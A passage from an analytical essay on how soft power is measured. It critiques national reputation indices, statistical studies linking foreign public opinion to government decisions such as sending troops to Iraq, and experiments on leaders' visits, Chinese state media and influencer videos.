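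A measure of soft power should also distinguish between a country's different qualities. In the 2026 Brand Finance index, countries' scores for a sustainable future have a correlation of 0.97 with their scores for business and trade, and 0.89 with reputation. The firm takes this as evidence that sustainability drives soft power. But a correlation of 0.97 means that the two sets of scores share about 94% of their variation, far more than one would expect if respondents were judging environmental policy and commerce separately. Respondents probably have a general impression of each country and repeat it across questions. Consistent with this, Brand Finance also reports that perceptions of sustainability often do not match countries' progress on the United Nations development goals, and that American scores fell in 2026 even in areas with no obvious connection to Trump's policies.

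### The IMF's statistical alternative

In *Measuring Soft Power*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Cevik and Padilha (2024) criticized existing indicators as mostly subjective, not always transparent and difficult to reproduce over time. They tried to build a more systematic index, which covers 66 countries from 2007 to 2021 and uses 29 indicators divided into commerce, culture, digital technology, education, global reach and institutions.

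The index first converts each indicator to a z-score, a country's distance from the average in standard deviations. Principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of indicators along which countries differ most, then sets the weights within each of the six dimensions. The overall index is the plain average of the six dimensions, shifted so that the median country scores zero.

This avoids picking weights by hand, but the results can be strange. In the education dimension, academic journal articles receive a weight of 0.33, and 15-year-olds' mathematics, science and reading scores in an international test together receive 0.62. Education spending receives 0.02, and years of schooling drop out. The technique gives more weight to indicators that move together, whether or not anybody abroad cares about them. A parliament is unlikely to approve a foreign base because the other country's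 teenagers are good at mathematics. Cevik and Padilha concede that weights are "essentially value judgments," whichever method produces them.

Unlike most people who build rankings, they tested their index against an outcome. They asked whether countries with more soft power have steadier real exchange rates, meaning the value of a currency against those of trading partners, adjusted for inflation. They measured how much each rate moved from month to month, and controlled for nine economic factors, earlier volatility, and fixed differences between countries and between years.

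The overall index had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.22). When its six dimensions were used instead, culture and global reach were significantly associated with lower volatility.

This is weak evidence about soft power in either direction. Cevik and Padilha say that no theoretical model links soft power to exchange-rate volatility. They also expected any effect to appear mainly in differences between countries, but controlling for fixed differences between countries removes most of that variation, so the test may have missed a real effect of the overall index. The result for culture and global reach is more encouraging, although testing six dimensions makes it more likely that one will be significant by chance. Even a firm link between soft power and steadier exchange rates would not show that another government had agreed to anything.

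### How the rankings disagree

The indices disagree most about Asia and the United States. Portland published its top 30 from samples of 50 to 60 countries, Cevik and Padilha ranked 66, and Brand Finance ranked 193.

| Country | McClory, 2015 | McClory, 2019 | Cevik and Padilha, 2021 data | Brand Finance, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3rd | 5th | Below 4th | 1st |
| United Kingdom | 1st | 2nd | Below 4th | 4th |
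| Germany | 2nd | 3rd | 3rd | 5th |
| Japan | 8th | 8th | 2nd | 3rd |
| South Korea | 20th | 19th | 1st | 11th |
| China | 30th | 27th | 4th | 2nd |
| Russia | Not in top 30 | 30th | Below 4th | 14th |

Some of these differences reflect real changes over eleven years, including whatever lies behind China's rise. But between 2019 and 2021 China went from 27th to fourth and South Korea from 19th to first. They could hardly have done so by becoming more attractive, so the method must account for most of both jumps. The United States gives another fairly clean comparison, because both rankings date from Trump's first term. Portland placed it fifth in 2019, while fDi Intelligence's *US tops global soft power ranking* reports that Brand Finance placed it first with 67.1 points, five more than Germany, although it ranked only 44th for relations with other countries.

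Soft power indices can rate the same country highly for different reasons. Brand Finance attributes South Korea's position largely to its pop music, television dramas and cosmetics. Cevik and Padilha ranked South Korea first because of its commercial strength, and found that it did worse on culture than most other high-scoring countries. The two indices therefore give governments conflicting guidance on whether to fund more television dramas.

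### Who the rankings are for

Brand Finance sells advice to the governments it ranks. In its 2026 report, the firm advertises custom studies that help a country identify weaknesses, compare itself with competitors and publicise strong results. The report also carries articles by officials from several ranked countries, including the United Arab Emirates, Estonia and El Salvador, and an article on China by correspondents of Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. In Brand Finance's *China now ranks higher than the US in global reputation* (2026), the firm's managing director for China refers to China's outreach as "our diplomatic and cultural outreach".

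The firm describes its analysis as independent and unbiased, and there is no evidence that any government has bought a better score. Having governments as clients is more likely to affect what the firm chooses to measure. A client can commission a campaign to seem friendlier and check the next year whether it has moved up the ranking. A finding that moving up made no difference to how other governments voted would be less welcome. Portland also advised governments on their reputations, so it was in a similar position.

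Researchers with closer ties to universities have proposed measuring more of the process. In 2026, Stuart MacDonald, Nicholas Cull and Hendrik Ohnesorge wrote *A new framework for understanding what makes soft power work* for the British Council, Britain's cultural relations organisation. The essay observes that existing measures count spending, track activities or survey perceptions without connecting them. Its framework has four layers, which are foundations, or underlying conditions such as the quality of government and social trust; assets, such as universities and museums; the infrastructure that delivers those assets abroad; and outcomes, which are a country's recognition and reputation.

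Their most original idea is to distinguish trust in strangers from trust confined to one's own group. They expect only the first to help a country abroad. They plan to combine survey data on trust with ratings of corruption and the rule of law, then test whether the resulting score predicts soft power after controlling for a country's wealth, population and spending. They will also test whether the same spending achieves more where trust is high. This would improve on counting assets such as museums. But they had not yet published their full method, and the final layer of their model is reputation, so even a successful test would not show an effect on policy.

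Another proposal, *Openness is the key to soft power* (2024), takes the perspective of the people being influenced. It begins by noting that people walked west, not east, when the Berlin Wall fell. Moving to a country is stronger evidence of attraction than rating it highly in a survey, but it is still a decision by individuals, not a government.

### Whether a ranking can predict a decision

There is no good evidence that any of these indices predicts what a government will do when another country asks it for something. The indices don't use such decisions to calculate their scores. The 2026 Brand Finance report does, however, include a speech in which Justin Trudeau, the former Canadian prime minister, credited relationships built during trade negotiations with helping Canada obtain COVID-19 vaccines and place a struggling Canadian airliner with Airbus. Those relationships may have helped,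 but Canada was also paying for the vaccines, and Airbus was getting what Trudeau called the best aircraft of its size.

A global score also cannot explain why two governments respond differently to similar requests from the same country, as Bulgaria and Turkey did over Iraq in 2003, because each country has only one score in any given year. But Brand Finance also collects results for each market. Researchers could use them to compare governments that face similar threats and are offered similar payments, and check whether those governments agree more often to requests from countries their own people rate highly.

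Those ratings would still come from the general public. Brand Finance used to survey policymakers and other specialists as well, but it stopped in 2022 because their answers resembled everyone else's. Dropping them may be a sensible way to save money on a reputation survey, but it excludes the respondents who matter most when a foreign government tries to persuade officials directly.

The ratings would also be about a country in general, while the polls that Goldsmith and Horiuchi used were about its foreign policy.

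## Statistical comparisons of foreign opinion and government policy

Two studies of whether foreign opinion affects government policy covered much the same years and some of the same decisions but reached very different conclusions, perhaps because they measured different opinions. In *The Political Consequences of Anti-Americanism*, Keohane and Katzenstein (2005, published 2007) relied mainly on opinion of the United States in general and found little sign that dislike had harmed the country. Goldsmith and Horiuchi used opinion of American foreign policy and concluded that it had a large effect on which countries sent troops to Iraq.

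### Looking for damage after 2001

In his 2004 presidential campaign, John Kerry argued that George W. Bush had antagonised America's friends and so made American goals harder to reach. To check claims like this, Keohane and Katzenstein looked for governments or consumers who had acted on a dislike of the United States even against their own interests. This was a demanding test. Opposing the invasion of Iraq was not enough to meet it, since a government could admire the United States and still think the invasion was a mistake.

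Cooperation against terrorism increased while opinion of the United States worsened. NATO began planning its first deployment outside its own region in late 2002, just as anti-American opinion rose sharply, and took command of the peacekeeping force in Afghanistan in August 2003. All 26 members contributed, including Germany, which fiercely opposed the Iraq war. The number of states that had ratified the international convention against terrorist financing rose from four in September 2001 to 117 by April 2004. When Washington demanded stricter security at foreign ports, governments accepted intrusive and costly measures, and 69 percent of the world's ports met the new standard within 18 months.

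These governments feared terrorism themselves, however, and could do much of the work out of public view. Keohane and Katzenstein concede that they might have cooperated more if their publics had liked the United States better. The evidence shows that an unpopular country can find partners, but it can't show whether unpopularity made those partners cooperate somewhat less.

Governments had more reason to refuse to support the United States over Iraq. Keohane and Katzenstein used a 2002 Pew Research Center poll to compare opinion in members and non-members of the "Coalition of the Willing", the 49 countries listed in a Senate resolution in March 2003. Among democracies, the median share of people with a favourable view of the United States was 72 percent in coalition members and 63 percent in non-members. Among non-democracies, the medians were 74 and 30 percent.

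Oddly, the gap was much wider in countries where citizens had few ways to punish their leaders. Something else probably influenced both rulers and the public. Four of the six non-democracies that stayed out were Egypt, Jordan, Lebanon and Pakistan, all with Muslim majorities.

The comparison among democracies also included few countries where the United States was unpopular. In an article for the Hoover Institution, Katzenstein and Keohane themselves point out that the United States was popular almost everywhere outside the Middle East as late as 2002. Favourable views fell below 50 percent in only three of the 31 democracies (Argentina, Bangladesh and Turkey). The Senate's list counted Turkey as a member, although its parliament had just refused to let American forces attack from its soil. With only three unfriendly democracies, one of them arguably misclassified, the test could easily miss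 a real effect.

They also drew on work by the political scientist Judith Kelley about the agreements that shielded Americans from the International Criminal Court. None of the 27 court members with a strong commitment to the rule of law signed such an agreement, while 21 of the 44 members with a weaker commitment did. Public opinion added no statistically significant explanatory power. Among the court's members, 73 percent of people in the countries that signed viewed the United States favourably, compared with 62 percent in those that did not, but the countries that signed were also less democratic. Kelley had opinion data for only 36 countries, so her result is better evidence that the rule of law mattered than that public opinion did not.

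Counting refused requests can also understate the damage, because a government that expects a refusal may never ask. Keohane and Katzenstein report that some well-informed observers thought American officials had become reluctant to make general requests after most allies ignored their pleas over the treaty banning land mines.

### Shoppers and tourists

Consumers can act on their opinions without waiting for a government. In a December 2004 poll, 20 percent of European and Canadian consumers said they were deliberately avoiding American products. To check this, Keohane and Katzenstein compared the European sales of Coca-Cola, McDonald's and Nike with those of Adidas, Cadbury Schweppes and Nestlé. Between 2000–01 and 2003–04, sales rose by an average of 49 percent for the American firms and 25 percent for the European ones. They concluded that reports of damage from boycotts were highly exaggerated.

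The comparison is much weaker than it looks because it measures the American firms' sales in dollars and the others' in European currencies. By Keohane and Katzenstein's own figures, the euro rose 37 percent against the dollar between July 2001 and July 2003, so an American company whose sales in euros were unchanged would have reported a gain of about a third in dollars. McDonald's gained roughly that much. Coca-Cola gained more, but its figures include the Middle East and parts of Asia. These sales figures cannot establish that there was no substantial boycott, though that may well be true.

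They found no strong link between opinion and tourism either. Of nine countries, China had the largest fall in visitors to the United States, 33 percent between 2001 and 2003, although 53 percent of Chinese respondents viewed the United States favourably. Visits fell by only 9 percent from the Netherlands, where opinion was less favourable. Ranking the nine countries by opinion and by lost visits gives a correlation of about 0.4, which is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance with so few countries.

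More recent evidence on companies is consistent with the original conclusion. The reputation consultancy Caliber found that American companies' scores in Europe had returned in 2025 to their level before Donald Trump's re-election, and that McDonald's score had risen. These scores are ratings, not sales figures, and Caliber sells reputation tracking.

### The exceptions, and why there are so few

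Keohane and Katzenstein acknowledge that hostile opinion may sometimes have mattered when a decision was already close. Their clearest case besides Turkey is Germany's election of September 2002. That July, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's party was trailing, and two-thirds of voters viewed his coalition negatively. He opened his campaign in August by warning against "adventurism" in Iraq, then ruled out German participation even if the United Nations approved the war. More than 70 percent of Germans agreed with him. His party closed the gap, helped by his handling of severe floods, and he narrowly won. His opponent, Edmund Stoiber, at first accused him of isolating Germany. But a few days before the vote, Stoiber reportedly said he might bar American forces from using German bases for an attack without UN support.

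Stoiber's change of position is better evidence than Schröder's victory, since the floods could explain the victory. Keohane and Katzenstein can't tell whether Germans were voting against the United States or only against the war. That distinction is central to their study, but it matters less for whether public opinion can change policy, because either kind of opinion would have done so.

In their concluding chapter, *Anti-Americanisms and the Polyvalence of America*, Katzenstein and Keohane (2005) offer an explanation for why hostility so rarely changes behaviour. The United States represents so many things that the same person can be drawn to some and repelled by others. Chinese students could throw rocks at the American embassy and then go to McDonald's to discuss their strategy. Leaders have reason to ignore their own and their voters' resentments when cooperation is useful, unless the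 issue is prominent and an election is near.

That last condition fits Germany in 2002. It is also close to the hypothesis that Goldsmith and Horiuchi set out to test.

### Three decisions of 2003

For each of 58 countries, Goldsmith and Horiuchi subtracted the share of negative answers about the effect of American foreign policy from the share of positive ones, averaging up to three Gallup International polls taken between June 2002 and May 2003. The results ranged from −0.56 in France and Vietnam to 0.785 in Albania. They also looked at three things the US government wanted in 2003: troops for Iraq, agreements giving Americans immunity from the International Criminal Court, and support in the UN General Assembly votes that the State Department considered important.

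The table gives the actual results for the less and more favourable halves of the sample, followed by the predictions of the study's statistical model. The predictions are for opinion scores of −0.41 and 0.12, one standard deviation below and above the mean. The model holds eleven other factors at their averages, including military aid, trade, income, NATO membership and whether a country already had troops in Afghanistan.

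| Decision | Less favourable half | More favourable half | Model, opinion low | Model, opinion high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent troops to Iraq | 21% | 55% | 0.2% | 64.1% |
| Immunity agreement in force | 10% | 31% | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Share of UN votes matching the US | 52% | 51% | 47.5% | 55.8% |

They had predicted that opinion would matter most on highly salient issues, the ones voters use to judge their leaders. Newspapers outside the United States usually ran more than twenty times as many articles on the Iraq war as on the General Assembly. In their model, the effect of opinion on UN votes is about one extra vote out of the 14 they counted.

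European countries seem to have coordinated their UN votes, which may be another reason why opinion had so little effect there. Public opinion differed greatly between France and Poland, and their governments took opposite sides on Iraq, yet both voted with the United States exactly two-thirds of the time, as did most other European countries in the sample. Chinese aid may also have influenced UN votes, which would make the effect of opinion about the United States even harder to detect.

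The same issue can be more salient in one country than in another. Few foreign publics paid attention to the immunity agreements, but Costa Ricans had celebrated when a Costa Rican judge won a seat on the court. A former diplomat there explained that the president could not risk another uproar. Costa Rica had no agreement in force by the end of 2003, even though its people had a more positive view of American foreign policy than most.

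The statistical support for the salience hypothesis depends heavily on the control variables. Without them, Goldsmith and Horiuchi's equations imply that the same rise in opinion increases the chance of sending troops from about 20 to 57 percent, and the chance of signing an immunity agreement from about 7 to 35 percent. These effects are fairly similar, even though press coverage of the two issues differs about tenfold. With the controls, an average country's predicted chance of signing an agreement starts near zero, so even a strong influence can add only a few percentage points.

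The comparison also covers only three issues, and they differ in more than salience. Sending soldiers to a war is costly and dangerous, and Washington threatened to cut military aid to countries that would not sign immunity agreements. The hypothesis is plausible, and Germany in 2002 fits it, but three decisions from one year are too few to separate the effect of salience from the effects of these other differences.

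### How far to trust the troop result

The figures of 0.2 and 64.1 percent are far too precise for the evidence. Only 22 of the 58 countries sent troops, and the model uses twelve predictors to explain which ones did. That is fewer than two troop-sending countries per predictor, while a common rule of thumb is about ten. With so many predictors, a model can classify nearly every country correctly by fitting peculiarities of the sample.

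Adding the controls raises the coefficient on opinion from 1.90 to 10.26 and its standard error by about the same proportion, from 0.65 to 3.19. The larger coefficient does not mean that opinion became five times as important. Goldsmith and Horiuchi used probit regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, which scales each coefficient relative to the variation the model leaves unexplained. When the other predictors explain more of that variation, the coefficient on opinion grows even if opinion's influence is unchanged. The coefficient can also grow without limit as a model comes close to separating the countries perfectly by outcome.

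Other coefficients are hard to believe. Having alliances similar to America's apparently made a country much less likely to send troops, while belonging to NATO made it much more likely. Those two factors overlap so much that the model probably divides one influence between them arbitrarily.

The model gives unfriendly countries a 0.2 percent chance of sending troops, yet three of the 13 countries with the most negative opinion (the Netherlands, Spain and South Korea) sent them. The model's figure applies to an imaginary country that is average in every other respect, so this is not a contradiction, but the simple estimate of about 20 percent is a better guide to real countries.

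Goldsmith and Horiuchi still found a significant, though smaller, effect of opinion on troop commitments when they used only polls taken before February 2003, which makes it less likely that governments had already persuaded their publics to accept a decision. The effect also remained significant when they estimated opinion for countries without polls, expanding the sample to 189 countries. They also tried to isolate the effect of opinion by predicting views of American foreign policy from general liking for the United States and its people. The effect held here too, but they had data for only 25 countries and treated the result with caution.

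None of these checks deals well with the need for American protection, which could make people friendlier to the United States and also make their government more willing to send troops. The model controls for NATO membership in 2002, but not for hopes of joining or fear of Russia. The sample includes 13 formerly communist countries in Europe and the Caucasus, nine of which sent troops. Without them, the gap between the more and less favourable halves shrinks from 34 percentage points to 20, with 40 percent of countries in the more favourable half sending troops and 20 percent in the less favourable half.

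Leaders are supposed to care about opinion because voters can remove them, so opinion should have more effect in democracies. A preliminary analysis by Goldsmith and Horiuchi found no sign of this, though the sample may have been too small to show a difference. Together with the wide gap that Keohane and Katzenstein found among non-democracies, this result suggests that some of the association between opinion and policy comes from conditions affecting both the public and the government.

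A moderate association remains in the direction that soft power theory predicts, on an issue where Layne's argument implies there should be almost none. Opinion probably accounts for part of this association, but the model cannot show how much.

### Bulgaria and Turkey

Bulgaria and Turkey show both what the association captures and what it leaves out. Using opinion alone, Goldsmith and Horiuchi's equation for the probability of sending troops is:

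P = Φ(−0.06 + 1.90 × opinion)

Here Φ converts a score into a probability using the normal curve. Bulgaria's average opinion score of −0.116 gives a 39 percent probability of sending troops, and Turkey's score of −0.524 gives 15 percent. Bulgaria sent troops and Turkey did not, so the ranking is right, though opinion alone would have made Bulgaria's participation slightly unlikely.

Both governments had strong reasons to agree. Turkey's leaders wanted American money and a say in the future of northern Iraq, where they feared the Kurds would become independent. Washington agreed that Turkey could deploy up to 40,000 troops there. But 90 to 95 percent of Turks opposed involvement in the war, and the share with a favourable view of the United States had fallen from 30 percent in 2002 to 12 percent.

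On 1 March, parliament voted 264 to 250 for the motion to admit American forces, but the motion failed because 19 abstentions left it three votes short of the required majority. The governing party was divided, the army had not explicitly backed the motion, and many Turks felt solidarity with other Muslims. The margin was so narrow that public hostility or any of these other factors could have decided the outcome without being the largest influence on it.

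In October 2003, parliament reversed itself and authorised sending Turkish troops to Iraq, although a strong majority of the public was still opposed, if less intensely. The troops never went because the Iraqis rejected the offer. Keohane and Katzenstein report this reversal. Goldsmith and Horiuchi's data accurately record that Turkey sent no troops in 2003, but they were studying the decision whether to send soldiers, and parliament had approved that. Turkey is the case that best illustrates the power of public opinion in March, but the October vote is evidence of its limits.

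### Opinion and exports

Exports are easier to measure than diplomatic support. In *Like Me, Buy Me* (2015), the economist Andrew Rose asked whether countries sell more to people who think well of them. He used annual BBC polls from 2006 to 2013, in which people in up to 46 countries judged whether each of up to 17 countries had a mainly positive or negative influence in the world.

Rose used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from their size, the distance between them and ties such as a shared language. In simplified form, his equation is:

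ln(exports from i to j) = γ × (j's net opinion of i) + ties between i and j + exporter-year effects + importer-year effects

The last two terms account for anything that affects all of a country's exports or imports in a given year, such as a recession or a new president. The coefficient γ then measures whether a country exports more than usual to places that like it more than usual. Rose estimated it at 0.80, so a one-percentage-point rise in net opinion goes with about 0.8 percent more exports. A country's opinion of the exporter did not predict how much it sold to that exporter in return.

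The result disappears under a stricter comparison. A shared history that the model captures only crudely may lead Britain to sell more to Australia than the model predicts, and may also lead Australians to think well of Britain. To allow for this, Rose gave every pair of countries its own baseline and looked at whether exports rose when opinion improved within the pair. The coefficient fell from 0.80 to 0.04.

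Rose suggests that eight years may be too short for such changes to show up. But the estimate was no less precise than before, with a standard error of 0.11 instead of 0.12, and its margin of error excludes anything close to 0.80. Errors in the polls could still hide an effect, since they matter more when a study relies on small changes from year to year. On this evidence, friendly countries trade more, but there is little reason to think that improving a country's image would increase its exports.

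A later paper, *Agent Orange* (Rose, 2019), used approval of a country's leaders instead and again found a positive association with exports. Rose conservatively estimated that the fall in approval of American leadership between 2016 and 2017, of more than 20 percentage points, reduced U.S. exports by at least $3 billion. That is a small share of the more than $2 trillion of goods and services the United States exports each year. Businesses and shoppers make most of the decisions to buy these exports, so neither paper shows a government changing its policy.

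### The fall in America's standing in 2025 and 2026

Keohane and Katzenstein had few unfriendly democracies to study, but there are now many more. The Daily Beast's *Humiliating Poll Reveals the Full Scale of Trump's Global Reputation Disaster* reports a Gallup survey of more than 130 countries in which median approval of American leadership fell from 39 percent in 2024 to 31 percent in 2025, below China's 36 percent. *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026) found that a median of 37 percent across 36 countries and territories viewed the United States favourably. According to WRVO (2026), people viewed China more favourably than the United States in 25 of the 36 and less favourably in six.

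The decline is largest on questions similar to those Goldsmith and Horiuchi thought should matter for policy. The table shows the share of people in six allied countries who considered the United States a reliable partner.

| Country | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 83% | 31% |
| Canada | 83% | 35% |
| Germany | 83% | 39% |
| Netherlands | 88% | 41% |
| United Kingdom | 82% | 49% |
| Poland | 85% | 57% |

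Only 23 percent of Germans thought the United States took the interests of countries like theirs into account, a lower share than in any of the surveys from 2002 to 2007, the years around the invasion of Iraq. General favourability may also have become a better guide to views of American policy. Pew Research Center's *In Trump's second term, international views of U.S. are increasingly linked* finds that a country's opinion of the United States is now more closely linked to its confidence in the American president. There are exceptions, such as Mexico, where 40 percent viewed the United States favourably but only 11 percent had confidence in Trump.

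Allies gave Trump much of what he asked for in 2025. In June, NATO's members agreed to raise defence and related spending to 5 percent of national income by 2035, although Spain said it would not need to spend that much. That summer, Japan, South Korea and the European Union accepted American tariffs of 15 percent on most of their goods. By then, more than half of people in France, Germany, Britain, Japan and South Korea lacked confidence in him, according to a 2025 Pew survey reported in NPR's *Majorities in key U.S. allies have no confidence in Trump's global leadership*. When Wike and colleagues asked about his tariffs in 2026, 8 percent of Germans, 14 percent of South Koreans and 15 percent of Japanese approved.

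These agreements support Layne's view that governments follow their interests, but they are not a clean test of soft power. The trade partners were avoiding higher tariffs that Trump had threatened, and such threats are hard power. European governments were also worried about Russia's war in Ukraine. On defence, distrust of the United States may have produced the result Washington wanted, since a country that doubts its protector has more reason to arm itself. Keohane and Katzenstein described a milder version of this after 2001, when distrust of the American approach to terrorism helped push European governments toward closer military cooperation.

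An unpopular country may also have to offer or threaten more to get the same agreement. Keohane and Katzenstein themselves raised the possibility that the United States would have to rely more on material resources if it lost its ability to persuade. Studies that record only whether a government agreed will miss the extra threats or payments. To detect them, researchers would have to compare what Washington offered or threatened to get similar concessions from friendly and unfriendly countries.

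Some evidence suggests that resisting Trump became politically rewarding. AS/COA's *Is Trump Helping Other World Leaders Gain Popularity Back Home?* describes leaders who benefited at home from quarrels with him, including Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, as her country faced threats of tariffs and military action. Sheinbaum, however, inherited part of her popularity from her predecessor. Opinion can change a policy only after political incentives shift in this way.

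The war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran on 28 February 2026 is a closer parallel to Iraq, because it was a highly salient military campaign that most foreign publics disliked. Wike and colleagues found that a median of 74 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling Iran. Israel, the only country where a clear majority approved (73 percent), was also the one that joined the war. But its government had its own reasons to fight Iran and would hardly have needed American popularity to persuade it.

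A repeat of Goldsmith and Horiuchi's study also could not use the 2026 polls to measure opinion before the war. Most or all of the interviews in every country took place after the war began, and Pew's researchers found signs that views of the United States worsened in some countries as the fighting continued. The 2025 surveys would be a safer starting point. Researchers could compare them with what Washington asked of each government during the war, such as access to bases and airspace, ships or money, and with what it was prepared to give in return.

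## Experiments on changing foreign public opinion

The studies that compared countries observed foreign opinion without trying to change it. They could not show whether a government can improve its standing abroad by trying, because governments put the most effort into countries they already have reasons to get on with. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing who sees a message. They show that governments can change what foreigners think of them, sometimes by a lot, though the largest effects come from people who watched material researchers showed them.

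### Leaders' visits

A president or prime minister visiting another country usually gives press conferences, attends ceremonies and poses for photographs with a host who wants the visit to go well. Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Matush (2021), in *Does Public Diplomacy Sway Foreign Public Opinion?*, measured how such visits affect public opinion in the host country. They used visits that happened to begin while interviewers for the Gallup World Poll, which records the date of every interview, were at work there. The study found 86 such visits between 2008 and 2018, by 15 leaders from nine countries to 38 host countries. It compared people interviewed in the five days before the leader's first day in the country with people interviewed in the five days after, 32,456 in total.

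Leaders do not schedule foreign trips around Gallup's polling, so Danes interviewed two days before Barack Obama arrived in December 2009 should be much like those interviewed two days after, except that the second group could have seen the visit on the news. Other events in the same week might also affect opinion of the visitor, but they are unlikely to favour the visitor consistently across 86 visits.

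The two groups differed significantly on four of 15 demographic characteristics, more than chance would usually produce. Interviewers may have reached different areas on different days. But adjusting for those four characteristics barely changed the result.

Approval of the visiting leader's job performance rose by 2.3 percentage points after a visit. Disapproval fell by 1.4 points, and the share of people with no opinion fell by 0.9 points. Approval of a foreign leader typically moves by about 5.5 points in a year, so a visit produced about 40 percent of a normal year's change. The rise lasted for about 20 days.

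News coverage seems to have been essential. Approval did not change after the 17 visits for which Goldsmith and colleagues found no reports of public events, and rose by 3.0 points after the others. Leaders in their first year in office gained 4.1 points, while those who had served more than five years gained 1.9. Visits probably work mostly by introducing a leader to people who had no firm view, and much less by winning over critics.

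The effect of visits on public opinion was still 1.9 points after excluding every visit that came with aid, a business deal or a threat, so hopes of payment do not explain it. Military and economic strength also made little difference, except in the most unequal third of visits, such as China's to Rwanda, where the visitor gained more.

Goldsmith and Horiuchi's simpler equation for the Iraq war gives a rough idea of how such a change could affect policy. A visit improves net opinion (approval minus disapproval) by about 3.7 points. Adding that to Bulgaria's score would have raised its predicted chance of sending troops from 39 to 42 percent. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that the whole association between opinion and troops is causal and that liking a leader matters as much as liking the country's foreign policy.

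Obama visited Britain in April 2016 and argued that it should stay in the European Union. He was very popular there, and voters would decide the question directly in a referendum. They voted to leave two months later, so his popularity was not enough to secure the result he wanted, though he may have persuaded some of them.

### Chinese and American state media in 19 countries

Governments also make their case through broadcasters. Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues (2022), in *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience*, tested real videos from the Chinese and American governments' foreign media on 6,276 people in 19 countries, including Kenya, Saudi Arabia, India, Mexico and Britain. A team member described the experiment in The Diplomat's *China’s Authoritarian Pitch Gains Ground Globally* (2024). The researchers randomly assigned people to watch two Chinese videos, two American videos,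 one from each country, or two nature videos. They then asked everyone whether they preferred China's or America's political and economic models.

| Videos watched | Preferred China's political model | Preferred China's economic model |
|---|---|---|
| Two nature videos | 16% | 30% |
| Two Chinese videos | 54% | 58% |
| One Chinese, one American | 32% | 40% |

The rise from 16 to 54 percent may not reflect a mass conversion, because it depends on how the researchers counted the answers. According to Domino Theory's *Chinese Messaging More Effective Than America’s*, respondents answered on a six-point scale, which has no neutral midpoint, so even people who hardly cared had to choose a side.

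Suppose people rate their preference on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the American model) to 6 (strongly prefer the Chinese model). Of every 100 people who watch nature videos, 84 choose 3 and 16 choose 4, for an average of 3.16, slightly on the American side of the 3.5 midpoint. If the Chinese videos move 38 of them from 3 to 4, the share preferring China's model rises from 16 to 54 percent, but the average rises by only 0.38 points, to 3.54.

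Real answers were surely more spread out, and the average may have moved further than in the example. But the example fits the journal version of the study, *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2025). Its abstract omits the 2022 abstract's figures of 16 and 54 percent and reports instead that the average respondent went from slightly preferring the American model to slightly preferring the Chinese one. This is still a large effect for two short videos.

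The forced choice also makes it hard to say whose videos were more persuasive. Mazzocco (2023), in *Chinese State Media Abroad*, reports that the American videos raised preference for the American political model by only 8 points. But if 84 percent already preferred it, the largest possible gain was 16 points, and the videos achieved about half of that. The Chinese videos gained 38 of a possible 84 points, or 45 percent. When opinion starts out this lopsided, two equally persuasive videos shown together would also pull it toward the middle. The 32 percent in the mixed group is therefore weak evidence that China's message was stronger.

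The Chinese videos emphasised results, such as growth, infrastructure and responsive government, while the American ones praised freedom and diversity in general terms. Respondents in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America were the most receptive to China's message. The Diplomat reports that people in Australia, Canada, Spain and Britain who saw both countries' videos preferred China's models. This is hard to reconcile with an overall figure of 32 percent, since these audiences were among the least receptive. More likely, their opinions shifted towards China, but most still did not prefer its models.

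Many respondents knew little about China. Among those who watched only nature videos, 43 percent believed that China has a democratic political system, and 48 percent believed that its citizens have the right to free speech. People with so little information can easily change their answers, as they seem to after visits by new leaders, and may just as easily change them back when they hear something else.

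### People who would not have watched

Outside a survey, people decide for themselves whether to watch Chinese state media, and those who choose it may differ from those who don't.

*Persuading the Enemy* introduced a design called Preference-Incorporating Choice and Assignment to study this problem with partisan media. The researchers ask people what they would choose to watch, then let some of them choose and randomly assign programmes to the rest. Because the assigned group includes people who would have avoided a programme, the researchers can estimate its effect on them separately from its effect on willing viewers.

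Egami, Green and colleagues applied the design described in *Placebo-Augmented PICA Design* (2025) to the China Global Television Network (CGTN), Beijing's international broadcaster. According to *Foreign influencer operations* (Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly, 2026), their study found that CGTN most persuades the people who are least likely to choose it. Few people choose to watch it, and those who do already think well of China.

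Self-selection can shrink a large experimental effect to almost nothing. Suppose 5 percent of a country would choose to watch CGTN, and watching it would change the minds of 2 percent of them and 20 percent of everyone else. An experiment that shows it to a cross-section of the country would find an effect of about 19 percentage points. In ordinary life only the 5 percent watch, so national opinion would move by 0.1 points.

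The trend in world opinion is consistent with this. Mazzocco cites an analysis of Pew data by Yu Xie and Yongai Jin, which found that views of China worsened between 2005 and 2018, although Beijing spent heavily on its foreign media for much of that time. Views might have worsened further without the broadcasts, but if a message that persuaded 38 percent of its audience had reached most people, the effect would probably have shown up in the polling data.

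### Influencers on a copy of TikTok

A social media feed avoids part of this problem by playing videos that its users did not ask for. Incerti and colleagues built an app that looked and scrolled like TikTok and recruited more than 8,500 Americans to use it for four minutes. Some participants got only entertainment or nature videos, some got videos from Chinese state media, and some got videos from influencers who regularly show China in a good light but are not known state outlets. A fifth had to watch every video, and the rest could skip.

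The table shows differences from participants who saw only entertainment or nature videos. The favourability scale has four points, from very unfavourable to very favourable, and the other rows are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Influencers, free to skip | Influencers, no skipping | State media, free to skip | State media, no skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourability towards China | +0.21 | +0.17 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
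| View of China's economy | +0.23 | +0.27 | 0.00 | +0.07 |
| View of its political system | +0.15 | +0.19 | 0.00 | +0.10 |
| View of its culture | +0.13 | +0.24 | −0.03 | +0.05 |

All the influencer effects are statistically significant. The increase of 0.21 is equivalent to about one viewer in five moving one step, for instance from "somewhat unfavourable" to "somewhat favourable". For state media, only the fall in favourability among people who were free to skip is significant at the usual 5 percent level.

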